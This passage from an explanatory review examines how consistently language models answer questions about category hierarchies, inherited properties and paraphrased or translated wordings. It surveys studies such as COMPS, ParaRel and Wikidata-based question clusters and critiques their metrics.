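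The researchers then took 40 pairs that at least one model had got wrong and asked twelve models about each pair, using two prompt forms. GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the 80 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 answered 86.3% and GPT-3.5 answered 60%. The ranking is rough because a model whose errors helped to select the pairs was at a disadvantage.

The test measures accuracy, so it can't show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and Ji and colleagues leave transitivity to future work. It does show how much extra context can shift a model towards one answer. When the prompt included both definitions and hierarchy information, DeepSeek-V3's errors on false pairs fell from nine to one, but its errors on true pairs rose from two to eleven. The added information seems to have made the model more likely to answer "no" rather than better at telling true pairs from false ones.

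Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested consistency directly in base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further to answer questions. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026. The researchers used each model's probabilities, rather than its answers to questions, to estimate the acceptability it assigned to a completion such as "A golden retriever is a dog". They then calculated how well these estimates satisfied a logical rule.

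Take the rule that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. Let *p* be the estimate for "dog" and *q* the estimate for "mammal". The rule fails only if the first statement holds and the second does not, so the degree to which it holds is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)

If both estimates are 0.5, the result is 0.75, which serves as the chance level. A model passes an example if it scores above 0.75.

Larger models passed less often. On transitivity, the pass rate fell from 81% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 40% for the largest one tested, from 76% to 56% for Qwen3, and from 53% to 35% for Llama 3. But the formula gives a high score to a model that accepts very little. A model with *p* and *q* both at 0.1 scores 0.91 and passes, while one with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.6 scores 0.64 and fails, even though it rates both statements as more acceptable than not.

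The larger models tended to give the specific category a higher estimate than the general one. That may only reflect how people write, since "A golden retriever is a dog" is a more natural sentence than "A golden retriever is a mammal". Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The negation results resemble BERT's. A model should accept exactly one of "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog", but the models beat chance on only 16% to 23% of such pairs.

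### Scattered slips or uncertain concepts

A figure such as "10% of clusters inconsistent" sounds as if the model were confused about one category in ten. It could also come from a much lower rate of error spread thinly over all the questions. Suppose a model gets each question wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The probability that a cluster of *n* questions receives mixed answers is

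1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ − *e*ⁿ

The second term is the probability that every answer is right, and the third is the probability that every answer is wrong. The table gives the resulting share of mixed clusters.

| Error rate per question | 4 questions | 6 questions | 12 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| 2.6% | 10.0% | 14.6% | 27.1% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 26.5% | 46.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 46.9% | 71.8% |

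With four questions per cluster, an error rate of 2.6% is enough to make 10% of clusters mixed. Clusters with more questions are mixed more often, even if the model is no worse at the subject. This accounts for a little of the result for music genres, whose clusters average 6.1 questions compared with 4.5 for software. At the same error rate, that difference would raise the share of mixed clusters from about 11% to 15%.

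A model that answers perfectly about most links but at random about 11.4% of them would also give mixed answers in 10% of clusters, because a set of four random answers is mixed seven times out of eight. This second model has no consistent answers about certain categories, whereas the first makes occasional slips. Their error rates on individual questions would also differ, at 2.6% for the first and 5.7% for the second, so we could use them to distinguish the two models.

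Independent slips alone don't seem to explain the published results. At an error rate of 2.6%, independent errors would make all four answers wrong in about one cluster in two million, but the 2025 models consistently disagreed with Wikidata in about one in fifty. Errors also seem to bunch together in the ten policies, where Mixtral-8x7B got 13.6% of the individual answers wrong. If these errors had been independent, about nine of the ten policies would have had at least one error, but only four did. Neither result shows how many of the mixed clusters come from slips.

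*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence for the models of late 2026, though it does not test conceptual relations. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which requires sixteen right answers in a row.

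| Model | Right on a single try | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap shows how quickly small error rates add up, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for questions about surgeons or birds. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The variants can also have different right answers, so a model that gets three right and one wrong has not necessarily contradicted itself.

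The distribution of errors is more relevant here. If a model failed a family because it lacked some ability, it should tend to fail several variants together, but Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind. Gemini 4 Carbon was fully reliable on 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four variants were independent. Different models often failed the same variant, so the failures were not random noise either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, while few failed any of the other three variants. If questions about categories behave similarly, many mixed clusters may come from one awkwardly worded question rather than from the model's doubt about the category.

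### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Mixed answers are contradictory only if the questions in a cluster are equivalent. In the 2024 test, "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?" is universal, so a single exception makes the answer "no". "Is a surgeon a medical specialist?" is more naturally read as a generic question, about surgeons in general. Generic statements vary in how many exceptions they allow. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples ranging from "Squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, to "Pit bulls attack children", which is true of only a few pit bulls.

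In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) adapted an experiment first done with children and adults to test models. They told models that all bears, bears, or some bears have an unfamiliar property, then asked whether a particular bear has it. Of ten models that process both images and text, they used two that reliably recognized the animals and understood "all" and "some". Like people, both models were most willing to extend the property after "all bears", less so after "bears" and least after "some bears".

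A model can therefore answer "yes" to the generic question about surgeons and "no" to the universal one without contradicting itself, for instance if it counts veterinary surgeons as surgeons but not as medical specialists. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues partly dealt with this in 2024 by telling the models to answer "yes" only if the statement holds for every instance. Under that instruction, a model should read all four wordings as universal, so mixed answers still count against it, though they may reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than confusion about surgeons.

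Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a generic statement as universal. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) describes earlier work in which models like BERT inferred "All ducks lay eggs" from "Ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks do. In *Generics are puzzling* (2024), three Mistral models treated "all" as the best-fitting quantifier for about 40% of generic sentences from ordinary text, which is probably more than the share that have no exceptions. A model that makes this mistake looks more consistent in a cluster than one that distinguishes generic from universal statements. The problem is greater in questions about properties, because most kind-of statements have few exceptions.

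The 2025 test used different wordings in different domains and dropped "Is every X a Y?" where it made no sense, as in "Is every algebra a mathematics?" One sample cluster includes questions about whether A is a subconcept, a type or a subcategory of B, and whether every kind of A is also a B. These questions are closer in meaning to each other than the 2024 questions were.

Language models wrote these paraphrases, however, and the researchers kept those that several models treated as equivalent. This probably lowers the measured rate of inconsistency, because the filter tends to remove wordings that would have drawn different answers. Users don't filter their questions this way. But models with similar training may also wrongly agree that two wordings are equivalent, and then different answers could be correct. The roughly 90% rate of consistent and correct answers, which Uceda-Sosa and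 colleagues cite as evidence that the method works, is weak support because agreement between models had already helped to select the questions. Having people judge a sample of the paraphrases would be a better check.

### Errors in the reference graph

The clusters also depend on Wikidata being right. An error in the graph has little effect on the measured inconsistency of a cluster about a single link. If Wikidata wrongly lists A as a kind of B, a model that correctly answers "no" to all four wordings will still be recorded as consistent. Errors matter more in path and inheritance clusters, because a model may reasonably accept each link in a chain and reject the conclusion, and its mixed answers will then count as inconsistent.

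Such chains are common in Wikidata. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, examined its hierarchy as it stood in May 2026. "Film" was a subclass of "video work", and "video work" was a subclass of "video recording", which Wikidata describes as a technique. Following the links further led to "condition", as if every film were a condition. In another chain, a book was a kind of communications medium, which is sensible, but also ended up as a kind of state. Each link may look acceptable by itself while the meaning drifts along the chain. (People's own category judgements are sometimes intransitive too.)

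Some errors in Wikidata come from contributors who confuse "subclass of" with "instance of", which is not transitive. The 2024 test merged the two relations, and although its published examples are sound, errors are harder to catch in a larger extract. Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, cite a 2021 count of about two million cases in which one class was both an instance and a subclass of another, up from about 15,000 in 2016. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) reports about 86,000 cases of a class placed under two categories that Wikidata declares to have no members in common, such as "abstract entity" and "concrete object". Peng and colleagues also found 36 loops, where a chain of "subclass of" links leads back to its starting point. In a loop, the rules for positive and inverse clusters assign opposite correct answers to the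 same question.

Peng and colleagues used language models to repair the hierarchy. For each link between A and B, they asked three models whether A is a subclass of B and whether B is a subclass of A, then took a majority vote. Two "yes" answers marked the categories as equivalent, and two "no" answers marked the link as a candidate for removal. They checked links one at a time, so the meaning could still drift along a chain, as it did from "book" to "state". Uceda-Sosa and colleagues likewise suggest using disagreements between models and Wikidata to find links that need human attention. Both approaches treat a model's answer as evidence against the graph, the reverse of the cluster tests. When the model and the graph disagree about whether one folk genre is a kind of another, someone who knows the music has to decide which is wrong.

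## Testing inheritance with matched sentences and invented words

A model that correctly answers that robins have wings may have inferred this from "bird" or reproduced it from training text about robins. Questions about real categories, such as the inheritance clusters on medical specialists, are therefore limited as tests of inference. To make memorization less useful, some researchers compare two sentences that differ in a single word, and others use invented words that appear rarely or never in the training text.

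### Leaving the model to supply the category

An early experiment shows how much memory can contribute. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model of the same type as BERT, to judge whether statements such as "A whale has a belly button" are true. In some tests they also gave it the rule that mammals have belly buttons, mixed with irrelevant statements, but it had to supply the fact that a whale is a mammal from memory.

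| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | 65.2% |
| The statement and the rule about mammals | 88.8% |
| The statement, the rule, and the fact that a whale is a mammal | 99.7% |

Half of the statements were true, so random guessing would score 50%. The model did clearly better than that on the statement alone, so it had already learned some of the answers or could predict them from the wording. The rise to 88.8% is better evidence of inference, because the rule helps only a model that can connect it to whales.

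The researchers also asked the model separately about the categories. It judged 99.7% of the statements correctly when its beliefs about the categories were correct, but only 13.0% when those beliefs were all wrong. With wrong beliefs, the model was mostly applying the rule properly to the wrong category, so its answers were false but consistent with each other. The results were similar for made-up properties, such as belonging to "group-1", which the model could not have remembered.

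However, RoBERTa had trained on about 31,000 examples of this kind of inference. When all of those examples included the category, the model learned to answer "false" whenever the category was missing. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply inheritance consistently, but not that models do so without such training.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) used COMPS, a set of 49,280 pairs of English sentences, to test models without training them for the task. Each pair gives the same property to two concepts, only one of which has it, as in "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly".

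The properties come from a study in which 123 people listed what they knew about everyday things. People tend to leave out obvious properties. The participants listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so researchers later filled such gaps by hand.

Each correct concept has four wrong partners. For the property "has striped patterns", the correct concept might be a zebra. Its partners are a horse, which is close to it in WordNet; a deer, which shares many of its properties; a giraffe, whose name appears in similar contexts; and a bat, chosen at random.

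To score a pair, the researchers compare the probability of "can fly" after "A robin" with its probability after "A penguin". They leave out the probability of the opening words so that a model doesn't score better just because "robin" is a more common word than "penguin". Guessing would get half the pairs right.

The 22 models in the main test had at most 6 billion parameters. They did well when the wrong concept was random, but their accuracy fell by up to 25 percentage points when it was similar to the right one. They were better at picking a bear over a bottle as something that breathes than at picking a walrus over a shark as a mammal. The best model, GPT-J from 2021, picked the right concept over all four wrong ones paired with it in only 53% of cases.

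### One invented word, then two

Misra and colleagues then added an invented word to the animal sentences. After "A wug is a robin", a model should give "a wug can fly" a higher probability than it does after "A wug is a penguin". Since the sentence about flying no longer mentions robins, the model can't simply be repeating a sentence from its training data.

But "robin" and "fly" still appear close together, and the model may be responding to that association without treating the wug as a robin. To check, the researchers added a second invented word as a distractor. After "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", a model should assign a higher probability to the wug flying than to the dax flying.

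The table shows the average accuracy of the 22 models, along with GPT-J's scores for one example about having hooves. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a higher probability.

| Type of sentence | GPT-J, horse | GPT-J, dog | Average accuracy, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invented word | −3.829 | −4.963 | 67.1% |
| One invented word | −2.153 | −3.392 | 68.9% |
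| Two invented words, wrong animal first | −2.919 | −2.895 | 59.2% |
| Two invented words, right animal first | −3.616 | −3.092 | 47.2% |

Adding one invented word barely changed the models' average score, but adding a second lowered it sharply, especially when the wrong animal came just before the sentence about the property. Models that process text from left to right tended to assign the property to whichever invented word came last. GPT-J did this so often that it scored 26 points below chance, even on pairs where it had got the plain version right.

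A model that always chose the last invented word would score 100% with the wrong animal first and 0% with the right animal first. Averaging the scores from the two orders cancels out this bias and gives 53.2%, barely better than guessing. By this measure, most of the apparent inheritance with one invented word came from the association between the animal and the property.

Adding the single invented word also showed that models were inconsistent. In 41.3% of the cases where they had chosen the wrong animal in the plain sentences, they chose the right one after the word was added. Together with the averages in the table, this implies that a model's preference stayed the same in roughly three out of four pairs.

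Larger models had the same trouble with distractors. On a smaller set of pairs, the biggest GPT-3 model and its GPT-3.5 successors got about 91% right with one invented word, but all fell below chance when the wrong animal came second. The choice of invented words mattered less. "Wug" comes from research on child language and appears online, so Misra and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters. The models' preferences were the same in 80% of pairs.

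They did not test people, who might also mix up a wug and a dax, and they gave the models no instructions. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) found that instructions and worked examples could produce correct inheritance. But the improvement was inconsistent, and after a small change to the task some models relied on shortcuts unrelated to meaning.

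### The same pairs in seventeen languages

If a model has a single concept of a toaster, it should know what toasters do in any language it can read. He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *XCOMPS*, translated the concepts and properties of COMPS to cover 17 languages and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They used three measures:

- asking the model which of two concepts has the property
- comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences
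- training a probe to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones by their hidden states

The model did worse in languages with less training data, such as Hungarian and Catalan, than in English. As with COMPS, it scored high only on pairs with a random wrong concept. It could pick a toaster over a wren as a device for heating food, but did worse when the alternative was a coffee maker. The probe results closely followed the sentence probabilities, which suggests that the difficulty with similar concepts does not come only from the testing method.

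The comparison between languages is weaker. He and colleagues report lower scores for languages that build words from many parts, and conclude that complex word forms make concepts harder for the model to capture. But GPT-4o wrote the final sentences, and some of the published samples are ungrammatical. The Hungarian sample leaves "toaster" in its dictionary form where the verb requires the accusative. Such errors are more likely in languages where nouns change form, so ungrammatical sentences may account for part of the difference in scores.

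Unlike those in COMPS, the sentence probabilities include the opening word. A model may therefore assign a higher probability to the sentence about a coffee maker partly because "coffee maker" is a more likely opening.

### Category membership or similarity

Models have trouble with similar concepts, so they may not use categories at all. A model might instead attribute the properties of birds to robins because robins resemble its general idea of a bird. It would then be less likely to attribute those properties to penguins. People show a similar effect.

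Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations by inventing the property instead of the animal. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" A model has not learned which things are daxable, so it has to rely on how birds and robins are related.

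Half of the 4,032 pairs combined a category with one of its members, and the other half combined it with something outside the category. Each half included both similar and dissimilar pairs. One measure of similarity came from word use and another from people's judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. On the odd-one-out measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to the bird category than a penguin (0.82) is, so explanations based on category membership and on similarity predict different answers.

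The researchers tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When similarity was based on people's judgements, the models gave the correct answer for category membership in 79% to 85% of cases. On average, they favoured "yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and "no" for most kinds of non-member. But similarity raised the probability of "yes" for both members and non-members, and Llama-3-8B on average favoured "yes" for similar non-members.

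So the models' answers depended mostly on category membership, while similarity affected how confident the models were. The paper also reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 between similarity and the probability of "yes". These overstate the separate effect of similarity, because members of a category tend to be more similar to it than non-members.

Lower confidence about penguins may be reasonable, because "Birds are daxable" is a generic statement and unusual birds are the most likely exceptions. Extending the property to bees is harder to justify, because the question includes no statement that insects are daxable.

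### Swapping the category inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of a hidden state that encodes the judgement "B is a kind of A". They used distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions in the hidden state. For example, they could take the hidden state for the question about birds and robins and replace its values along those directions with values from a question about birds and orchids. If the directions encode the judgement, the model's answer should change from "yes" to "no".

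The next table shows how often swaps had the predicted result. The difficult cases are members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. Similarity is based on people's judgements.

| Model | Answers that fit category membership | Successful swaps, all types of case | Successful swaps, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
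| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The researchers conclude from the drop in the last column that category membership and similarity are entangled inside the models. The drop was only three to five points when similarity was measured by word use.

A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that the models probably answer the difficult cases less accurately. On the full range of cases, swaps succeeded about as often as the models answered correctly, and a swap can hardly produce an answer that the model would not have given anyway. Comparing the last column with the models' accuracy on the same difficult cases would show whether the swaps add anything to the behavioural result.

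### Categories invented from scratch

Even when a property is invented, a model can still draw on its training text about real animals such as birds and bees. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented the categories as well. They mixed sentences about eight made-up things into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Things in the same category shared made-up properties, but no sentence named a category.

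One of the eight also had a property that the training text never gave to its closest relative. For that relative, the trained models gave this property a higher probability than properties of things in other categories. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the difference disappeared. Models can therefore pick up a hierarchy from patterns of shared properties alone.

With the same amount of data, larger models generalized less in this way. They also memorized the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this made grouping things together less necessary. This matches the finding from the yes/no clusters that larger models are not reliably more consistent, although all these models are small by current standards.

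The experiment can't show whether models rely on category membership or similarity, because belonging to one of these categories only means sharing properties with its other members. The inference is also weaker than inheritance, because if robins have some property, sparrows may well have it too, but not necessarily.

### Plausibility along a chain of hypernyms

A different test checks how plausible a model rates an event at every level of a chain of categories. *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (Porada, Suleman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a RoBERTa model that rated it plausible for a person to breathe but not for a dentist.

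A universal property of a category also holds for its subcategories, but a plausible one may not. It is plausible that a person gives birth, but not that a man does. The researchers expect plausibility to rise as the category becomes more general, peak at the most suitable level, and then fall. For example, "a bird flies" is more plausible than either "a penguin flies" or "an animal flies".

They measure departures from this pattern with two metrics, both of which use every run of three neighbouring scores, *a*, *b* and *c*. Concavity Delta measures how far the middle score falls below the average of its neighbours. For each run it is

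(*a* + *c*)/2 − *b*

or zero if that is negative, and the metric is the mean over all runs. The Local Extremum Rate is the share of runs in which the middle score is either higher than both neighbours or lower than both. Lower values are supposed to mean greater consistency.

Here is a chain of four events with scores from two invented models.

| | Penguin flies | Bird flies | Animal flies | Organism flies | Concavity Delta | Local Extremum Rate |
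|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each chain has two runs of three. In Model B's first run, the middle value is 0.3 and its neighbours average 0.7, so the shortfall is 0.4. The second run has no shortfall, so the mean shortfall is 0.2. Model A behaves exactly as the researchers expect, yet its Local Extremum Rate is 0.5 because the correct peak at "bird" counts as an extremum.

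Porada and colleagues tested RoBERTa on two sets of simple events that people had labelled plausible or implausible. The table gives the AUROC for each set, a measure of how well the model's scores separate plausible from implausible events.

| Model | Concavity Delta | Local Extremum Rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without plausibility training | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.56, 0.57 |
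| RoBERTa trained to judge plausibility | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.67 |
| The same, with hypernyms added to the input | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| The same as the second row, using the highest score in the chain | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.67, 0.74 |

In a sequence of three random numbers, the second is the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time, so the untrained model's rate was close to chance. Training helped somewhat, but giving the model the hypernyms made almost no difference.

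The method in the last row guarantees a Local Extremum Rate of zero because it gives each event the highest score among the event itself and all its more general versions. Scores can then never rise as the category widens, so they cannot peak in the middle. But "a penguin flies" must also score at least as high as "a bird flies", contrary to the example that motivated the metrics, so a rate of zero is a poor goal. The method did agree better with people's judgements, perhaps because events like penguins flying were rare in the two sets.

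Some of the chains were also wrong. For example, the program that chose word senses gave "dog" in "dog cooks turkey" the sense "contemptible person."

Porada's doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), also reports this study, with the same figures. It adds that later work found that larger models, such as GPT-3.5, sometimes agree with the plausibility labels more closely than people agree with each other. This finding concerns accuracy on single events, so it doesn't show whether those models' scores are consistent along a chain.

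### Properties with exceptions

Many properties have exceptions. Most birds can fly, for example, but some can't. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models on such exceptions. It describes hierarchies of invented categories in which a property passes down unless something blocks it, then adds one fact at a time and asks after each whether a particular thing has the property. If a fact blocks the property for one branch, the model's answer should change for that branch but not for neighbouring ones.

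GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded, answered 93% and 97% of questions correctly on two types of simple hierarchy, and 71% and 80% on more complex versions. It was 25 points less accurate when a new fact should have overturned its "yes" answer than when the fact supported it. This gap was much smaller when models reasoned before answering. Qwen3-32B's gap shrank from 30 points to 7, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had almost none.

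The stronger models also handled irrelevant facts, which had caused many errors in COMPS. When a new fact concerned another branch, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer more than a third of the time, but GPT-5.1 did so less than 1% of the time. The COMPS failures with a second invented word are therefore not a reliable guide to newer models, although the two tests elicit answers differently.

Sadhu and colleagues state every rule and exception in the prompt, so their test measures how well a model follows a description, not whether it has learned which real birds can't fly. A model with a sound concept of birds should also keep accepting the general statement when given an exception. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* describes a test in which researchers take a statement that a model accepts, such as "Birds fly", and ask about it again after adding that penguins don't fly.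 They repeat the question after a supporting example, such as owls, and after an unrelated fact about hoes, to check whether any added sentence changes the answer.

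## Changing the words and keeping the meaning

A researcher can also ask about familiar things in different words. If two expressions mean the same to a model, swapping one for the other should not change its answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Does a physician need a licence?" and "no" to "Does a doctor need a licence?" Either it does not treat "physician" and "doctor" as synonyms, or it fails to apply the same requirement to both.

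### When a swap may change the right answer

Some swaps change the right answer even though both expressions stand for the same thing. In 1892 the philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who does not know this may believe that the morning star is a planet and the evening star is not. If a model is asked whether this person believes the morning star is a planet, and then whether they believe the evening star is, it can correctly answer yes and then no. A swap can also change the right answer to a question about the exact words someone used.

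Near-synonyms are another exception. "Simmer" is close in meaning to "boil", but swapping them in a recipe may ruin the sauce. Register, the level of formality, affects some measures and not others. Changing "child" to "kid" should rarely change a yes/no answer, but "kid" is more common in casual writing, so the swap will change the probabilities the model assigns to the words around it.

Translation changes every word of a question, and the right answer can depend on who is likely to be asking. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that health systems and expectations of treatment differ between cultures, so a medical question may need different answers in different languages. This problem mostly doesn't arise with questions about plain facts, such as the year a writer was born.

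### Paraphrases from experts

An early test of this kind is ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It covers 38 relations with 328 sentence patterns, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". The model fills each blank from a list of possible answers.

The consistency score is the share of pattern pairs that get the same answer. A fact with *n* patterns has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For example, BERT-large completed three sentences about the maker of a Nissan car with "Nissan", "Renault" and "Renault". One of the three pairs agrees, so this fact scores 33%.

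The models tested were all from 2018 and 2019. BERT-large was the most consistent, with an average of 61.1%. It scored 92% for capital cities but 44% for the owners of things. A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation would score 100% for consistency, although only 23.1% of its answers would be right.

Some of ParaRel's patterns are only near-synonyms. It pairs "is produced by" with "is created by", although one company can design a product that another makes. Elazar and colleagues call such pairs "quasi-paraphrases". Graduate students checked a sample of the pairs and accepted 95.5% of them.

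The researchers also tried to make BERT-base more consistent. For each pair of patterns, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers and added a penalty for any difference:

*D*(*Q*₁‖*Q*₂) + *D*(*Q*₂‖*Q*₁)

Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two sets of probabilities, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The total training loss was λ*L*c + *L*MLM, where *L*c is the sum of these penalties, *L*MLM is the usual loss for predicting missing words, and λ sets the weight of *L*c relative to *L*MLM. The model trained on three relations, and the table shows its results on 25 others.

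| Version of BERT-base | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Trained with both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Trained without word prediction | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Nearly half of the gain in consistency came from extra training on the patterns, since the model improved by 2.7 points even without the penalty. Trained with the penalty alone, it became far more consistent but lost most of its accuracy.

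Training for consistency still involves trade-offs. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on right answers raised accuracy the most. Another method raised consistency the most, but its gains did not carry over to answers the models wrote freely.

### Paraphrases from the model itself

ParaRel is open to the objection that outsiders decided which patterns mean the same. If a model treats "created" and "produced" as different, its different answers do not contradict each other. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, answer this objection by having the model supply the alternative wordings. They tested a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 in four steps:

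1. They asked it a set of questions in English.
2. They had it paraphrase the questions, or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish.
3. They asked it the new versions.
4. They compared the two sets of answers with each other, whether or not the answers were right.

If the model itself translated a question from English into German, it is hard to argue that the two versions mean different things to it.

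GPT-3.5's answers were slightly random, so the researchers also asked each English question twice in identical words. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

| Question | Same words again | English paraphrase | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number, from place in the periodic table | 91.1 | 77.8 | 67.8–71.1 |
| Olympic 100-metre medallists | 90.5 | 82.4 | 75.7–83.8 |
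| Olympic downhill medallists | 88.9 | 61.5 | 59.8–76.9 |
| A writer's year of birth | 87.1 | 82.7 | 77.3–81.2 |
| A company's headquarters | 97.4 | 91.2 | 84.8–89.4 |

Paraphrasing had the largest effect on the downhill questions. It changed 38.5% of the answers, though accuracy fell only from 37.6% to 31.6%, a drop that changing just 6% of the answers could have produced. For writers, paraphrasing changed 17.3% of the answers, but repeating the question word for word changed 12.9%, so most of the instability there had little to do with wording.

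Some of the changes were only in spelling. The published examples of inconsistency include the pairs "Didier Défago" and "Didier Defago", and "Dublin" and "Dublino". The researchers had listed accepted spellings for the correct answers, but the lists missed some variants.

### Bad translation or failure at the task

A poor translation could also change an answer. Ohmer and colleagues' arithmetic questions, which spell out numbers in words, make it possible to separate translation errors from errors in addition. GPT-3.5 got 99.4% of the sums right in English but only 45.2% in German. It translated both numbers correctly in 99.6% of the German questions, so its trouble there was with the addition. In Swedish, it translated the numbers correctly in 81.0% of questions and got 19.2% of the sums right, so translation errors explain only part of the failure.

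The researchers ran similar checks on four standard tests of language understanding. Translation quality had little connection with whether the answer changed. When they replaced the model's translations of the test material with existing reference translations, consistency fell in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 points.

They then changed only the instruction or only the material it applied to. Here are the percentages of answers that stayed the same with German translations.

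| Task | Instruction in German | Material in German | Both in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 77.8 | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 57.9 | 88.5 | 51.2 |
| Which of two statements fits a premise better? | 94.0 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage | 94.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

In the second task, most of the changes came from the instruction, so the model seems to have interpreted the task differently in the two languages. In the last task, the changes came mainly from the passages and questions.

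A paraphrase written by a model may be inaccurate. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased an instruction about whether a premise "entails" a hypothesis, it replaced "entails" with "supports", which is a weaker relation. A stricter test would also ask the model whether its two wordings mean the same thing, and count only the pairs it accepts.

### Synonym swaps in newer models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in three standard tests and gave the altered tests to 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. When they changed the sentence structure instead, it fell by only 1.64 points.

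The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on particular words. But another model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose the synonyms, and some of its choices were poor. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of a theory, to "Ladder of necessities". On a reading test where the program could not change the answer phrase, synonyms lowered scores by 3.38 points and structural changes by 2.72, a much smaller difference. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a similar problem. Synonym swaps in students' answers harmed a model's grading more than typing errors did, but some swaps had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

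Larger models lost more points on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as a sign that they are less robust. But larger models also started with higher accuracy, so they had more points to lose. Guessing gives 25% on a test with four options. As a share of accuracy above that level, a calculation the paper does not make, GPT-OSS-120B lost about 16% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost about 21%.

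In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more carefully. They kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for the same information and a second program found that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with these checks 92% to 98% of the time. The 13 models, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, usually lost less than 5 points of accuracy when the questions were paraphrased. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases.

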